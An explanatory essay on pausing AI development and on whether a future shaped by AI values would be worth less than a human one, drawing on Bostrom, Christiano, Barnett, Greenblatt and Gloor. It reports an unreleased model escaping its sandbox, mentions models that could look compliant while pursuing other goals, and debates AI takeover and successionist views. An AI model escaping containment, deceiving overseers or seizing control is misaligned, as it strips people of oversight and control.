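# Pausing AI to Study Its Values, and When Before AGI to Slow Down

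## What a pause is, and the two questions about it

An AI pause is a deliberate halt, for a limited or open-ended time, to training or deploying more capable AI. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, and a pause is the extreme case. Most proponents fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them, and want to give safety research time to catch up. Opponents doubt that a pause would hold, or that it would make the world safer if it did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023 with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The idea came back in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each held up some of their own training.

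### Capability and values

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some definitions of AGI are stricter, such as the one in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which requires AI to match the best humans on almost any task. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop just short of AGI, because developers and governments would have to agree on what counts as AGI.

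An AI system's values are whatever it tends to pursue or prefer across situations, whether or not anyone intended it. Having values in this sense does not require consciousness or a moral outlook. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers or users did not want it to have. Misalignment is therefore relative to what particular people want, and a misaligned system's values may be good or bad by some other standard. A system could be perfectly aligned with a tyrant, for example, or misaligned because it gives more weight to animal suffering than its developer does.

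### What stops during a pause

The 2023 letter called for a fairly narrow pause, in which all laboratories would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The count later passed 31,000.

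Research in general and the use of products already on the market could continue. Since "more powerful than GPT-4" has no exact meaning, the Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold on the computation used in a training run. It also conceded that the new rules and institutions it hoped for would take longer than six months to build.

Even people who wanted AI to slow down had doubts about this version. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence supported slowing development immediately, but pointed out that OpenAI was perhaps the only company able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months. A pause that bound only OpenAI would let its rivals catch up, and OpenAI might then respond with an even larger training run than it had planned. The post favored a standing requirement that outsiders audit each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities.

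A pause can halt training, which prevents a more capable model from being made, or halt deployment, which delays the use of a model that is already finished. Deployment happens in stages, since a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it to the public. Anthropic made separate decisions about training and deployment in 2026. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company postponed pretraining its next model (the long and costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities), postponed the full internal deployment of another, and suspended public releases of new frontier models (the most capable of their day).

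A conditional pause has no set date. It begins when a model reaches a stated capability or fails a stated safety condition. Conditions can also determine when a pause ends. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The prohibition would be permanent if that consensus never came. The statement had more than 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter reprinted it.

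People who say they favour or oppose "a pause" can therefore be talking about quite different policies. This became plain in September 2023, when a debate ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, the online meeting place of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Everyone who took part thought AI dangerous, and they still could not agree on what a pause was. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, found five positions:

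- a simple pause, like the six-month halt in the letter, which the organisers could find nobody to defend;
- a surgical pause, which saves the halt for the moment just before dangerous AI and fits its length to the leader's lead, the time by which the leading developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival;
- a regulatory pause, which lasts until governments have an agency able to vet new models roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines;
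- a total stop, for those who expect dangerous systems to fool any regulator;
- no pause.

David Manheim, who argued for the regulatory version, wrote afterwards that many opponents had been attacking something its supporters were not proposing.

### Three moments

The positions also differ over whether to halt now, just before AGI, or after AGI-capable systems exist but before they are widely deployed.

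The 2023 letter called for an immediate halt. The Planned Obsolescence post says the most important time to halt training is just before AGI, when the next model anyone trains would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. Developers would then hold off on training it and work on alignment with the models they already had, for as long as they needed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a still later halt. He divides the time before deployment into Phase 1, which lasts until full AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2, which is any further delay people choose before rolling it out at scale. In many of his models, the best policy is to move fast through Phase 1 and then briefly halt deployment in Phase 2.

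Writers on the subject often treat the last two moments as one. This is fine for some purposes, since both fall within the final stage, the period from shortly before developers reach AGI until its wide deployment. But after the training run, researchers can examine the system itself rather than only its predecessors. The system also brings new risks, because thieves can copy it and it can do damage inside the laboratory. Such risks are no longer hypothetical for weaker systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Some supporters of a total stop think that merely testing a sufficiently capable system could be catastrophic, in which case a pause in Phase 2 would come too late.

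It is also uncertain whether anyone would recognise the moment just before AGI. Astral Codex Ten lists this as the obvious problem with a surgical pause, along with the difficulty of knowing how large the front-runner's lead is.

### The standard case for delay

The usual argument for slowing down, at least among people who care most about the long-term future, combines a claim about what is at stake with a claim about what delay achieves.

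The claim about stakes goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which opens with an apparent argument for haste. Suppose an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, with its roughly 10^13 stars. If computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17, the civilisation could simulate about 10^38 human lives at a time. Each century of delay then loses about 10^38 potential lives, or some 10^29 every second. Even if only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

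Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Delay would therefore lose far less of the future than an existential catastrophe, which would destroy nearly all of it. On his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years (one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years). By that estimate, a six-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one chance in two billion.

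Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use it to mean the value lost through extinction or a future that goes wrong.

The other step is the empirical claim that delay lowers the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, because it gives researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to prepare. Together with the claim about stakes, this makes almost any delay seem worth having.

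The argument depends on this step more than the huge numbers suggest. If the stakes make lost time almost irrelevant, they also make it a mistake to pause when doing so raises the risk by even one chance in two billion. A pause could plausibly raise risk by creating an overhang, in which computing power or methods accumulate during the pause and developers use them all at once when it ends, so that a single large jump replaces a series of small steps. It could also raise risk if careful developers obey the pause while careless ones continue. The 2003 argument shows that the decision should depend on whether a pause lowers risk on balance, but it doesn't establish whether the benefits of extra research outweigh these effects.

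The claim about stakes also has a gap when the danger is AI. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An asteroid could annihilate such life, but an AI takeover might not, since the AI systems would themselves be intelligent and come from Earth, and they might settle the galaxies that humans would have settled. Such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if the future it led to were worth far less than the one it replaced. Critics of the standard case say that its defenders have mostly assumed that it would be worth far less.

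### Whose welfare counts

The argument also depends on a view about which people matter. The impersonal view counts the welfare of all possible future beings, including those whose existence depends on what people choose now. The 10^38 lives enter the calculation only on this view. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice that comes close to counting only the living. As Bostrom notes, almost any large choice changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so hardly any future person would exist under every policy.

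On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it kills the people alive at the time. In 2003 that meant about six billion people losing an average of some 40 years of life each. Bostrom puts this loss in the same broad range as the toll of poverty, hunger and disease, which is terrible but not so large that it outweighs everything else. The exchange rate of ten million years of delay per percentage point of risk no longer holds either, because everyone the view counts would die long before the delay ended.

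He then gives a reason to favour speed. Advanced technology might halt ageing in time for some people now alive, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. If very long lives in much better conditions are valuable enough, even a small chance of them matters a great deal, and more people die before they can benefit with each year of delay. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A total utilitarian, who counts all possible lives, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

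### The two questions

One question about the purpose of a pause is whether time spent studying AI systems' values benefits everyone, including people who would accept an AI-directed future. In such a future, AI systems make the main decisions based on their own values. The standard case for a pause assumes a preference for a human-directed future, in which humans, or AI acting on their behalf, make those decisions. Most of the 2023 debate assumed the same. Manheim concluded from that debate that the participants differed much more in their predictions than in their values, with optimists about alignment opposing a pause and pessimists supporting one. A person who would be content to see AI take over differs in values, so forecasts of how well developers will control AI will not settle that disagreement.

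*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes reporting that Anthropic employees have come to expect that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, disputed the reporting and rejected the idea.

The other question is when to slow down. If companies and governments will tolerate only a limited slowdown, should they use it now, or just before AGI, or after AGI exists but before it is widely deployed? Without a limit, they would have little need to choose. The Planned Obsolescence author preferred to slow down immediately and then slow down more later.

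The answers depend on five quantities. The first is the stakes, meaning the difference in value between the futures that a pause makes more likely and those it makes less likely. The stakes vary with one's view of whose welfare counts and what AI systems would do with the future. The second is what people can learn during the pause. The value of that information is how much better they expect to choose with it than without it, and it is zero if no finding would change the choice. Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about how much anyone can learn from a model's behaviour. Nora Belrose took developers' success at making language models behave as a sign that alignment was going well, while others replied that the same training might produce systems that give acceptable answers to the people in charge but pursue different goals.

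Waiting also has a downside. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. This has to be weighed against safety progress, the rate at which research lowers the chance that deploying AGI ends in catastrophe. If that rate is the same at every stage, the date of a pause matters little for safety. But if it jumps once researchers can study the real system, a month's pause late in the process could improve safety as much as a year's pause now.

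The last quantity is the chance that a pause happens at all. A developer that stops while its rivals continue falls behind, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged. A plan to stop at the ideal moment is worth little if nobody is then willing or able to carry it out.

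## Would a future shaped by AI values be worth less?

In the standard case for delay, an AI takeover is a loss on the scale of extinction. Whether that is right depends on how good an AI-directed future would be, and people who agree about most of the dangers of AI have very different views on this.

### Good successors

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons why someone might be glad if AI systems spread through the universe and got what they wanted. The systems might be aligned, meaning they want what humans want, so humans would have given nothing up. Or they might want something else and flourish on their own terms, in a way that humans could endorse. Christiano spent most of his time on the first possibility but thought the second was a plausible fallback. If forced to guess, he would say that the fallback could recover about a quarter of the expected value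 lost by building misaligned AI, though he thought more reflection might change that figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent.

By his definition, an AI is a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as a future with aligned AI. An AI whose future was worth a quarter as much would fall far short of that.

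An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve decent treatment, even if nobody else has any reason to satisfy its preferences. Christiano thought the preferences matter more in the long run, since they determine what happens to the other stars and galaxies. He worried that compassionate people would go from caring about an AI's welfare to approving of whatever it chose to do, especially once companies could build systems optimised to win sympathy. He thought corporations were as good a comparison for AI as children, the comparison optimists tend to make, and that an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising some strange goal derived from profit.

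To show that at least some misaligned AIs would be good successors, he described a way of building one that he admitted was wildly impractical. Engineers simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces an intelligent civilisation. Just before that civilisation reaches our level of maturity, the engineers show its members the real world and hand over control. These people are aliens running on computers, and nobody has aligned them. But they came about in much the same way as we did, and it is hard to say why the universe should be shaped by our values rather than theirs. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and gain another outside somebody else's simulation, and all of them would avoid the 10 per cent chance of extinction.

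Ruthless civilisations would exploit the arrangement by accepting a new world and keeping the old one too. The engineers would therefore hand over control only to a civilisation that would do the same for others. Christiano added that people facing this choice also have a selfish reason to hand over control, because they might be in a simulation themselves, with someone outside checking how kind they are. One reader objected that predicting how an alien society would behave could be about as hard as alignment. The test is also circular, since a civilisation passes only if it would pick successors that pass.

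The example is evidence against the view that only human values could make a good future. It is much weaker evidence about the systems companies are building, which do not come from rerunning evolution. Christiano still strongly preferred aligned AI, because people who have it can keep thinking and hand over control later if they decide to, whereas they cannot take back a handover. But he called "which AIs are good successors?" neglected and time-sensitive, and it was his best guess at the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. Unlike most moral questions, it can't wait until someone has solved alignment, because it matters most if nobody does.

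### Barnett's challenge

Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI pauses, made a similar argument against the standard case in posts from 2024 and 2025. In his view, AI systems, unlike an asteroid, could settle the galaxies in our place. An impartial utilitarian gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, whatever they are made of, and so needs some evidence that an AI civilisation would create less value than a human one before accepting the standard case. Barnett looked for such evidence and found little.

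A future shaped by AI values might be worth less if misaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. Barnett sees no reason to expect this, since both kinds would probably go through similar training. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, and many leading theories explain consciousness in terms of information processing that a computer could carry out. An AI with a silly goal could still enjoy achieving it, just as a human could enjoy getting a luxury wristwatch, which is also a fairly arbitrary goal.

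The other possible reason is that aligned AIs would be more likely to fill the universe with happy beings, because some humans want that. Barnett thinks this reason is more plausible, but still weak. Few humans are total utilitarians. Most of the conscious creatures people deliberately create are farm animals raised for food, and many people would rather leave nature alone than convert it into something with more welfare. Since humans are not very utilitarian themselves, and AI systems that learn from human writing will probably pick up human moral concepts, he sees no strong reason to expect AIs to be less utilitarian than humans.

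Barnett concluded that preventing misalignment could be good or bad on impartial utilitarian grounds, and is plausibly close to neutral. He says people who still treat AI takeover as the loss of the whole future are favouring their own species. But he agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and he supports alignment work for their sake. He also grants that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for example by arguing that AIs will lack consciousness or cause immense suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay have seldom done so.

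Critics replied that Barnett had shifted the burden of proof. They argued that valuing an AI civilisation about as highly as ours is also a strong claim, and that knowing almost nothing about either doesn't show that they are equal. Barnett accepts that the uncertainty is large and says it favours neither side. But Christiano's point about keeping options open holds even if the two futures look equally good on average, provided that humans would use the option well, which Barnett doubts.

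### Where the value would come from

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Barnett's 2024 post, arguing that it concentrated on the wrong sources of value. Barnett wrote mostly about economic life, including which AI workers would be conscious and whose consumption would satisfy whom. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in the far future to come from agents who set out to create it. A computer designed to run the best possible experiences could hold far more value than one of the same size that manages a factory and happens to be conscious. If it held a hundred times as much, for example, devoting 1 per cent of all computers to such experiences would create about as much value as the other 99 per cent created incidentally.

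Altruists need not be a majority for this to work. Greenblatt imagines that 10 per cent of resources belong to people who reflect on their morals and want to do good on a vast scale, while the rest belong to people who compete for status. The status-seekers might bid for land on Earth or the most attractive stars, leaving the altruists to buy computing power cheaply. AIs could also be selfish or thoughtless, so he thinks those failings roughly cancel out, and the comparison depends on how much good the thoughtful minority on each side would do. He expects humans who reflect carefully to converge largely on views like his own, and expects less from AIs, because training may leave them with complicated and slightly broken aims. Small differences could matter a great deal. For example, two agents might both want to maximise good experiences but disagree so much about which ones are good that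 each thinks the other achieves a hundredth of what it could.

Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether an agent creates it for itself or for others, so an AI that gives itself intense pleasure does as much good as an altruist. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents have little reason to create many new minds, and that about ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient use of a universe. This seems right, but it applies equally to selfish humans and selfish AIs, so the comparison still depends on how reflection would change each. Greenblatt said that he was explaining why Barnett's post missed the point, not making the full case for human control. In that exchange, he mostly states his expectation that humans would converge better than AIs rather than arguing for it.

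He also pointed out an odd consequence of Barnett's view. If humans and accidental AIs would both waste most of the universe, an AI carefully designed to have good values would be far better than either. That would be a reason to work on Christiano's question before handing anything over to AI.

*Losing the Future*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a more general reason to expect little value by accident. Neurons are not the fastest possible computers, and an AI that can redesign everything has no need to keep the arrangements that evolution happened to find. A particular feature of minds will probably exist in the distant future only if something wants it there. Humans would presumably want rich happiness, tied to the events of people's lives. If nothing in charge wants that for its own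 sake, the universe may contain little of it.

Barnett's octopus is evidence on the other side, since consciousness evolved without anyone intending it. But evolution worked under constraints that engineers can avoid. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain help it learn. In the usual training of a language model, a separate algorithm adjusts the model according to its errors, and the model does not receive the error signal as an input. One of Barnett's critics suggested that pleasure and pain might solve a problem that only brains have. He gave something like this perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right, and called the number very made up.

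If minds do arise by accident, they may also suffer. Researchers who study the risk of extreme future suffering point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour. A superintelligence might find pain an efficient way to control worker robots or smaller programs, and might lack the empathy that makes humans hesitate. An AI-directed future could then be worse than an empty universe. Alignment would not remove this risk entirely, because an AI that cared only about humans could be just as indifferent to the suffering of its own subsystems. If an AI took over the galaxies but created nothing good or bad in them, the result might still be worse than an extinction that left them untouched, if alien civilisations would otherwise have put them to better use.

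Barnett can escape some of these objections because he cares more about preferences than about experiences. He thinks a universe of paperclips could have value if the beings in it wanted paperclips. In a later exchange, a critic accepted this for the sake of argument and showed that AI futures would still not all be equally good. A paperclip-maximising AI might enslave other AIs that want something different. AIs that all want to copy themselves might multiply until nearly all of them lack the resources to do so. Or simple machines might make all the paperclips, with hardly any minds around to have their preferences satisfied. A preference utilitarian should therefore want to know which of these futures is coming.

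### Heirs

Barnett also compares AI takeover with the replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone alive today, a group he calls "shumanity", will eventually die. People with somewhat different values will then run the world, and shumanity's particular values will disappear. He asks why, if that is tolerable, it would be so much worse for the heirs to be AIs.

The usual reply is that our children share our genes and grow up in our culture, so they are likely to care about many of the same things. One critic illustrated this with a toy model in which there are a million possible sets of values. Humanity holds a thousand of them in equal measure, including yours, so your values get one-thousandth of the weight in a human future. An AI civilisation holds S sets picked at random from the million. The probability that yours are among them is S in a million, and if they are, they get a weight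 of 1/S. Their expected weight is therefore one in a million, whatever S is, which is a thousand times less than in a human future.

The factor of a thousand comes entirely from the assumption that AI values are a fresh random draw. Developers train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, so the draw is far from random, though nobody knows how far. Barnett also applied the argument to future humans. Utilitarianism barely existed as a doctrine 500 years ago, and may not last another 500. The critic partly agreed, since a future generation that believed it had a duty to enslave its enemies would also be bad news. But he still thought that he had more in common with future humans than with AIs, and that people will soon be able to shape their successors' values more deliberately than before.

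*Why I Am Not a Successionist* does not try to be impartial. Its author prefers family members to random people with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill them to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. The essay accepts a slow transformation of humanity if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. This explains why Barnett's comparison strikes many people as wrong. Parents usually help to bring up the people who succeed them, and the children do not take over by force.

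Others think this attachment to the human form is a prejudice. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, and called it arrogant to think our form should last forever. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) urges people to free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they become. Christiano's comparison with PepsiCo is a problem for both views, because even if humans are not the final form of intelligent life, it doesn't follow that any other form would be acceptable.

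One can also defend human survival without ranking species. Potential AIs do not exist and have no preferences yet, so nobody wrongs them by not creating them. Existing humans do have preferences, and most want humanity to continue. A couple who would rather have a baby than a robot have a reason to have the baby, even though neither would suffer from not existing. Like other person-affecting arguments, this one gives no weight to future humans who might never exist, so it rests on living people's wish for humanity to continue.

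Barnett doubts that the wish is very strong. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia, then dies peacefully and leaves the world to sentient aliens. In the second, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the second future combines humanity's survival with extreme misery, so the choice shows only that people don't value survival above everything else.

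### How far to trust human values

So far, the critics have mostly measured AI futures by human standards. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask whether those standards deserve so much trust. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection did something similar to our values by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

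Some of these arguments target all of morality. In the most ambitious version, human values are deeply mistaken and cannot be corrected, so nobody can make even a reasonable guess at what AI should value. Dale and Saad consider these arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes. More limited versions target particular values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution, or the preference for one's own species. Debunking the last of these would leave open the relative moral standing of humans and AIs, which must be settled to resolve this dispute. Dale and Saad add that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

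This weakens the case for human values but does little to support AI values. If AI systems learn their values from human writing, they may inherit evolution's mistakes, and training may add more. Debunking arguments are also strongest against people who believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Barnett does not believe in such facts, and neither do some of his critics, who say openly that they want the future to go well by their own standards. Learning where a value came from need not give them a reason to abandon it.

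A human-directed future might also be bad for a more practical reason: a few very bad people could be in charge. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in 2025 that if a small group used AI to take over the world, the result could be worse than a takeover by AI. Humans often fall short of their own moral standards, and evolution and ordinary life frequently reward selfishness and cruelty. Developers can choose what they reward in an AI, and they can monitor its behaviour much more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

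If an AI has seized the world against its developers' wishes, its training has failed in at least one important way, so the good behaviour of AI in general is weak evidence about how this one would behave. A similar selection effect applies to people, since those who seize absolute power are unlikely to be among the kindest. Even a cruel dictator would probably want some things that other humans recognise as good, though, and it is less clear that such an AI would. Because humans differ in this way, a supporter of human control has to say which humans would be in control. A policy that prevented AI takeover by concentrating advanced AI in a few hands might only replace one danger with the other.

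### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are moral, and no experiment on an AI system would resolve them. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether to welcome it as a successor, because they disagree about whether people may favour their own species or family, whether merely possible beings matter morally, or whether a satisfied preference has value when nobody experiences the satisfaction.

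Other disagreements depend on what AI systems are like. The toy model assumes that AI values have little to do with human ones, while Barnett expects them to be fairly similar. Researchers can study how closely an AI system's preferences follow the moral ideas in its training data, whether it cares about the welfare of others without being asked, and whether its preferences stay the same when it has more power. They can also study whether training produces slightly broken aims, as Greenblatt worries.

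Examining a model can show whether it processes information in the way a given theory of consciousness requires, but not whether that theory is true. A hedonist, who thinks that only experiences matter, would need to know both. Barnett would be satisfied with evidence of complex, long-term goals, which is easier to get.

Several empirical claims in the dispute are about people rather than AI. Greenblatt's case for human control depends on what people would want after reflecting for much longer than anyone ever has, and on how altruists would fare in a future economy. Davidson's case depends partly on who would seize power. Studying AI systems can improve estimates of how AI would shape the future, but it leaves estimates of what humans would do almost as uncertain as before.

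## Why studying AI values might pay whichever values one prefers

Even if Barnett is right that an AI-directed future could be worth as much as a human-directed one, some AI-directed futures would be much better than others. Anyone willing to let AI inherit the world therefore has a reason to care which AI inherits it. This suggests a case for pausing that doesn't depend on keeping humans in charge.

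Lukas Gloor made this case to Barnett in February 2025 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a running thread of Barnett's short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gloor mentioned that another commenter, Brad West, had already made a similar point.

### Gloor's argument

Gloor granted, for the sake of argument, that AI values matter at least as much as human values and that a future full of AIs would be at least as important as one under human control. He then asked whether it would still make sense to pause and study what developers are doing, so that they could give future AIs the best start they reasonably can. He compared AI development to growing an alien species that might take over from us. Even for someone who finds that acceptable, how developers train the aliens and what world they release them into could make the result much better or worse.

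His examples are mostly about character and circumstances rather than ultimate goals. Developers might produce AIs with social instincts, or at least without antisocial ones. Other character traits affect how well an agent forms peaceful coalitions. AIs would also need tools for coordinating, such as better lie detectors and reliable sources of information, and would do worse if they started out amid information warfare. Their starting position matters too, because an AI created in the middle of a contest with rival AIs may have to grab what it can, while one without close rivals can proceed slowly and deliberately. Gloor tentatively added the way an AI makes decisions about agents it can reason about but never contact.

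These traits are attractive because they seem useful whatever an AI ultimately wants. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants music, both lose when they fight over a galaxy and destroy half of it. Gloor was cautious about this, and put a question mark after his suggestion that some traits are robustly worse than others. For example, AIs that are good at forming coalitions with each other could form one against humans. He suggested that developers might as well also make AIs inclined to be nice to humans, since humans already exist and have goals. Barnett supports alignment work for the sake of living people, so he has little reason to object.

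Barnett replied that he understood and agreed with the motivation. In January 2024, he had argued that the risk of an AI coup comes mainly from poor institutions rather than from the personal values of AIs. For instance, if the law treats AIs as slaves who don't own their labour, they have a strong incentive to rebel. He wanted legal and social structures that are predictable but can adapt without collapsing. This is much like what Gloor meant by good starting conditions. The two disagree mainly about whether anyone has to stop building AI to work on those conditions.

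### What a study would be worth

A value-of-information calculation makes Gloor's argument more precise. Suppose a human-directed future is worth 100 units, and an AI-directed future is worth 150 if the AI's values are good and 20 if they are bad. These numbers are invented, but they favour neither side, because they allow for AI turning out better or worse than humans.

If p is the probability that the AI's values are good, the AI-directed future has an expected value of 150p + 20(1 − p). This equals 100, the value of keeping humans in control, when p is about 62 per cent. Someone should hand control to the AI only if they think good values are more likely than that.

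A sceptic who puts the chance of good values at 40 per cent would keep control, which is worth 100, because handing over has an expected value of 72. A perfect study would find good values 40 per cent of the time, and the sceptic would then hand over and get 150. The other 60 per cent of the time, the sceptic would keep control and get 100. The average is 120, a gain of 20 over deciding without the study.

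An enthusiast who puts the chance that the AI's values are good at 70 per cent would hand over without a study and expect 111. With a perfect study, the enthusiast would hand over only if the values were good, which raises the average to 135, a gain of 24. The sceptic and the enthusiast can therefore agree that the study is worth having even though they disagree about AI. The sceptic might find out that AI is better than expected, and the enthusiast might avoid a disaster.

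Real studies make mistakes, so suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the AI's values are good or bad. The sceptic then has a 44 per cent chance of seeing a favourable result: a 32 per cent chance of a correct one and a 12 per cent chance of a mistaken one. A favourable result raises the sceptic's probability that the values are good to 73 per cent, which is enough to justify handing over. With this study, the sceptic's expected value is 106.4, a gain of 6.4, while the enthusiast gains 12.2.

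| Chance that AI values are good | Choice without a study | Expected value without a study | Gain from a perfect study | Gain from a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | Keep human control | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | Keep human control | 100 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 70% | Hand over | 111 | 24 | 12.2 |
| 90% | Hand over | 137 | 8 | 0 |
| 99% | Hand over | 148.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

A perfect study would be useful to everyone except people who are already nearly certain, who would gain almost nothing. Fallible research helps fewer people. The 80 per cent study is worthless to anyone whose initial confidence in AI values is below about 29 per cent or above about 86 per cent, because neither result would change what they do. Someone who is 90 per cent confident does not hold an extreme view, but would need a better study to justify waiting.

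Gloor hoped that research would improve the AIs themselves as well as help people choose between two given futures. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of good values adds 1.3 units to the AI-directed future, so raising the chance from 70 to 80 per cent is worth 13 units to the enthusiast. The enthusiast would gain this even if a human-directed future were no longer possible, whereas a study that only helped people choose would then have no value. The sceptic gains less easily, because raising the chance from 40 to 60 per cent brings the AI-directed future to 98 units, which is still worse than keeping control.

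Few people may be certain enough about AI values to gain nothing from studying them, but nobody seems to have asked them directly. The nearest evidence is in the replies to *A reflection on the posts I have written* (Barnett, 2025), the post that Gloor was answering. David Moss reported that a survey had asked effective altruists whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. About 47 per cent disagreed, 22 per cent agreed, and nearly a third did neither. Among those who gave AI risk top priority, 37 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed. The survey didn't measure how confident people are that AI values will be good, but it shows that the people most worried about AI are far from unanimous about where future value will lie.

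Barnett, who thinks the uncertainty about AI values favours neither side, concluded in another discussion that acceleration is as reasonable a default as delay. He added that if a 51 per cent chance that delay is better were enough to justify a pause, people would keep changing course as their estimates shifted. He recommended suspending judgment about the far future and looking at benefits and drawbacks that are easier to assess.

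That is a fair criticism of anyone who simply assumes that AI values are bad. But a person who can't decide between the two futures has the most to gain from finding out more. In the example, a perfect study is worth the most, about 31 units, when keeping control and handing over look equally good. Barnett's conclusion follows only if the missing evidence can't be obtained, or if the downsides of getting it outweigh its value.

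### Keeping the option open

The example also assumes that people can't undo a handover. If they could hand over today and take control back as soon as they noticed bad values, the enthusiast would get close to 135 without waiting for a study. Christiano preferred aligned AI because he doubted that people could take control back in this way.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a choice of this kind, whether to develop a natural area now or preserve it for the time being, when development is irreversible and its costs and benefits will become clearer later. A planner who compares only the expected benefits will be too quick to develop, because preservation also lets the planner use what is learned later. Economists call this advantage option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from a related idea, and even someone who cares only about average outcomes,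 not about avoiding risk, should count it.

In February 2024, emre kaplan made the same argument about AI in a comment on the Forum. He argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible and that researchers are still learning about AI, so taking more time before training the most powerful systems should reduce the chance of getting stuck with a mediocre future. He thought a 2 per cent better chance of utopia was far more important than reaching it ten years sooner.

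Barnett answered that all actions are in some sense irreversible, and asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution to preserve option value. He thought that if people had followed this rule in the past, they would have paused all sorts of social, material and moral progress. In a planned essay, he also gave nineteenth-century China as a warning, because its rigid institutions delayed industrialisation without preventing it and left the country open to subjugation by foreign powers. He thought the Qing dynasty would have done better by its own values if it had tried to industrialise.

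A third commenter, Michael_PJ, replied that people at the time probably couldn't have used whatever they learned by delaying the industrial revolution, but that if they could have, delay might have been right. They didn't know, as we do, that it would go well overall. This seems the better way to think about it. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay only when a change is hard to undo and waiting will reveal something useful about it. Nobody in 1780 could have studied a small industrial civilisation in a laboratory, but AI researchers can study models that at least somewhat resemble the ones they will build next. The Qing example is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that whoever waits may lose the ability to decide at all.

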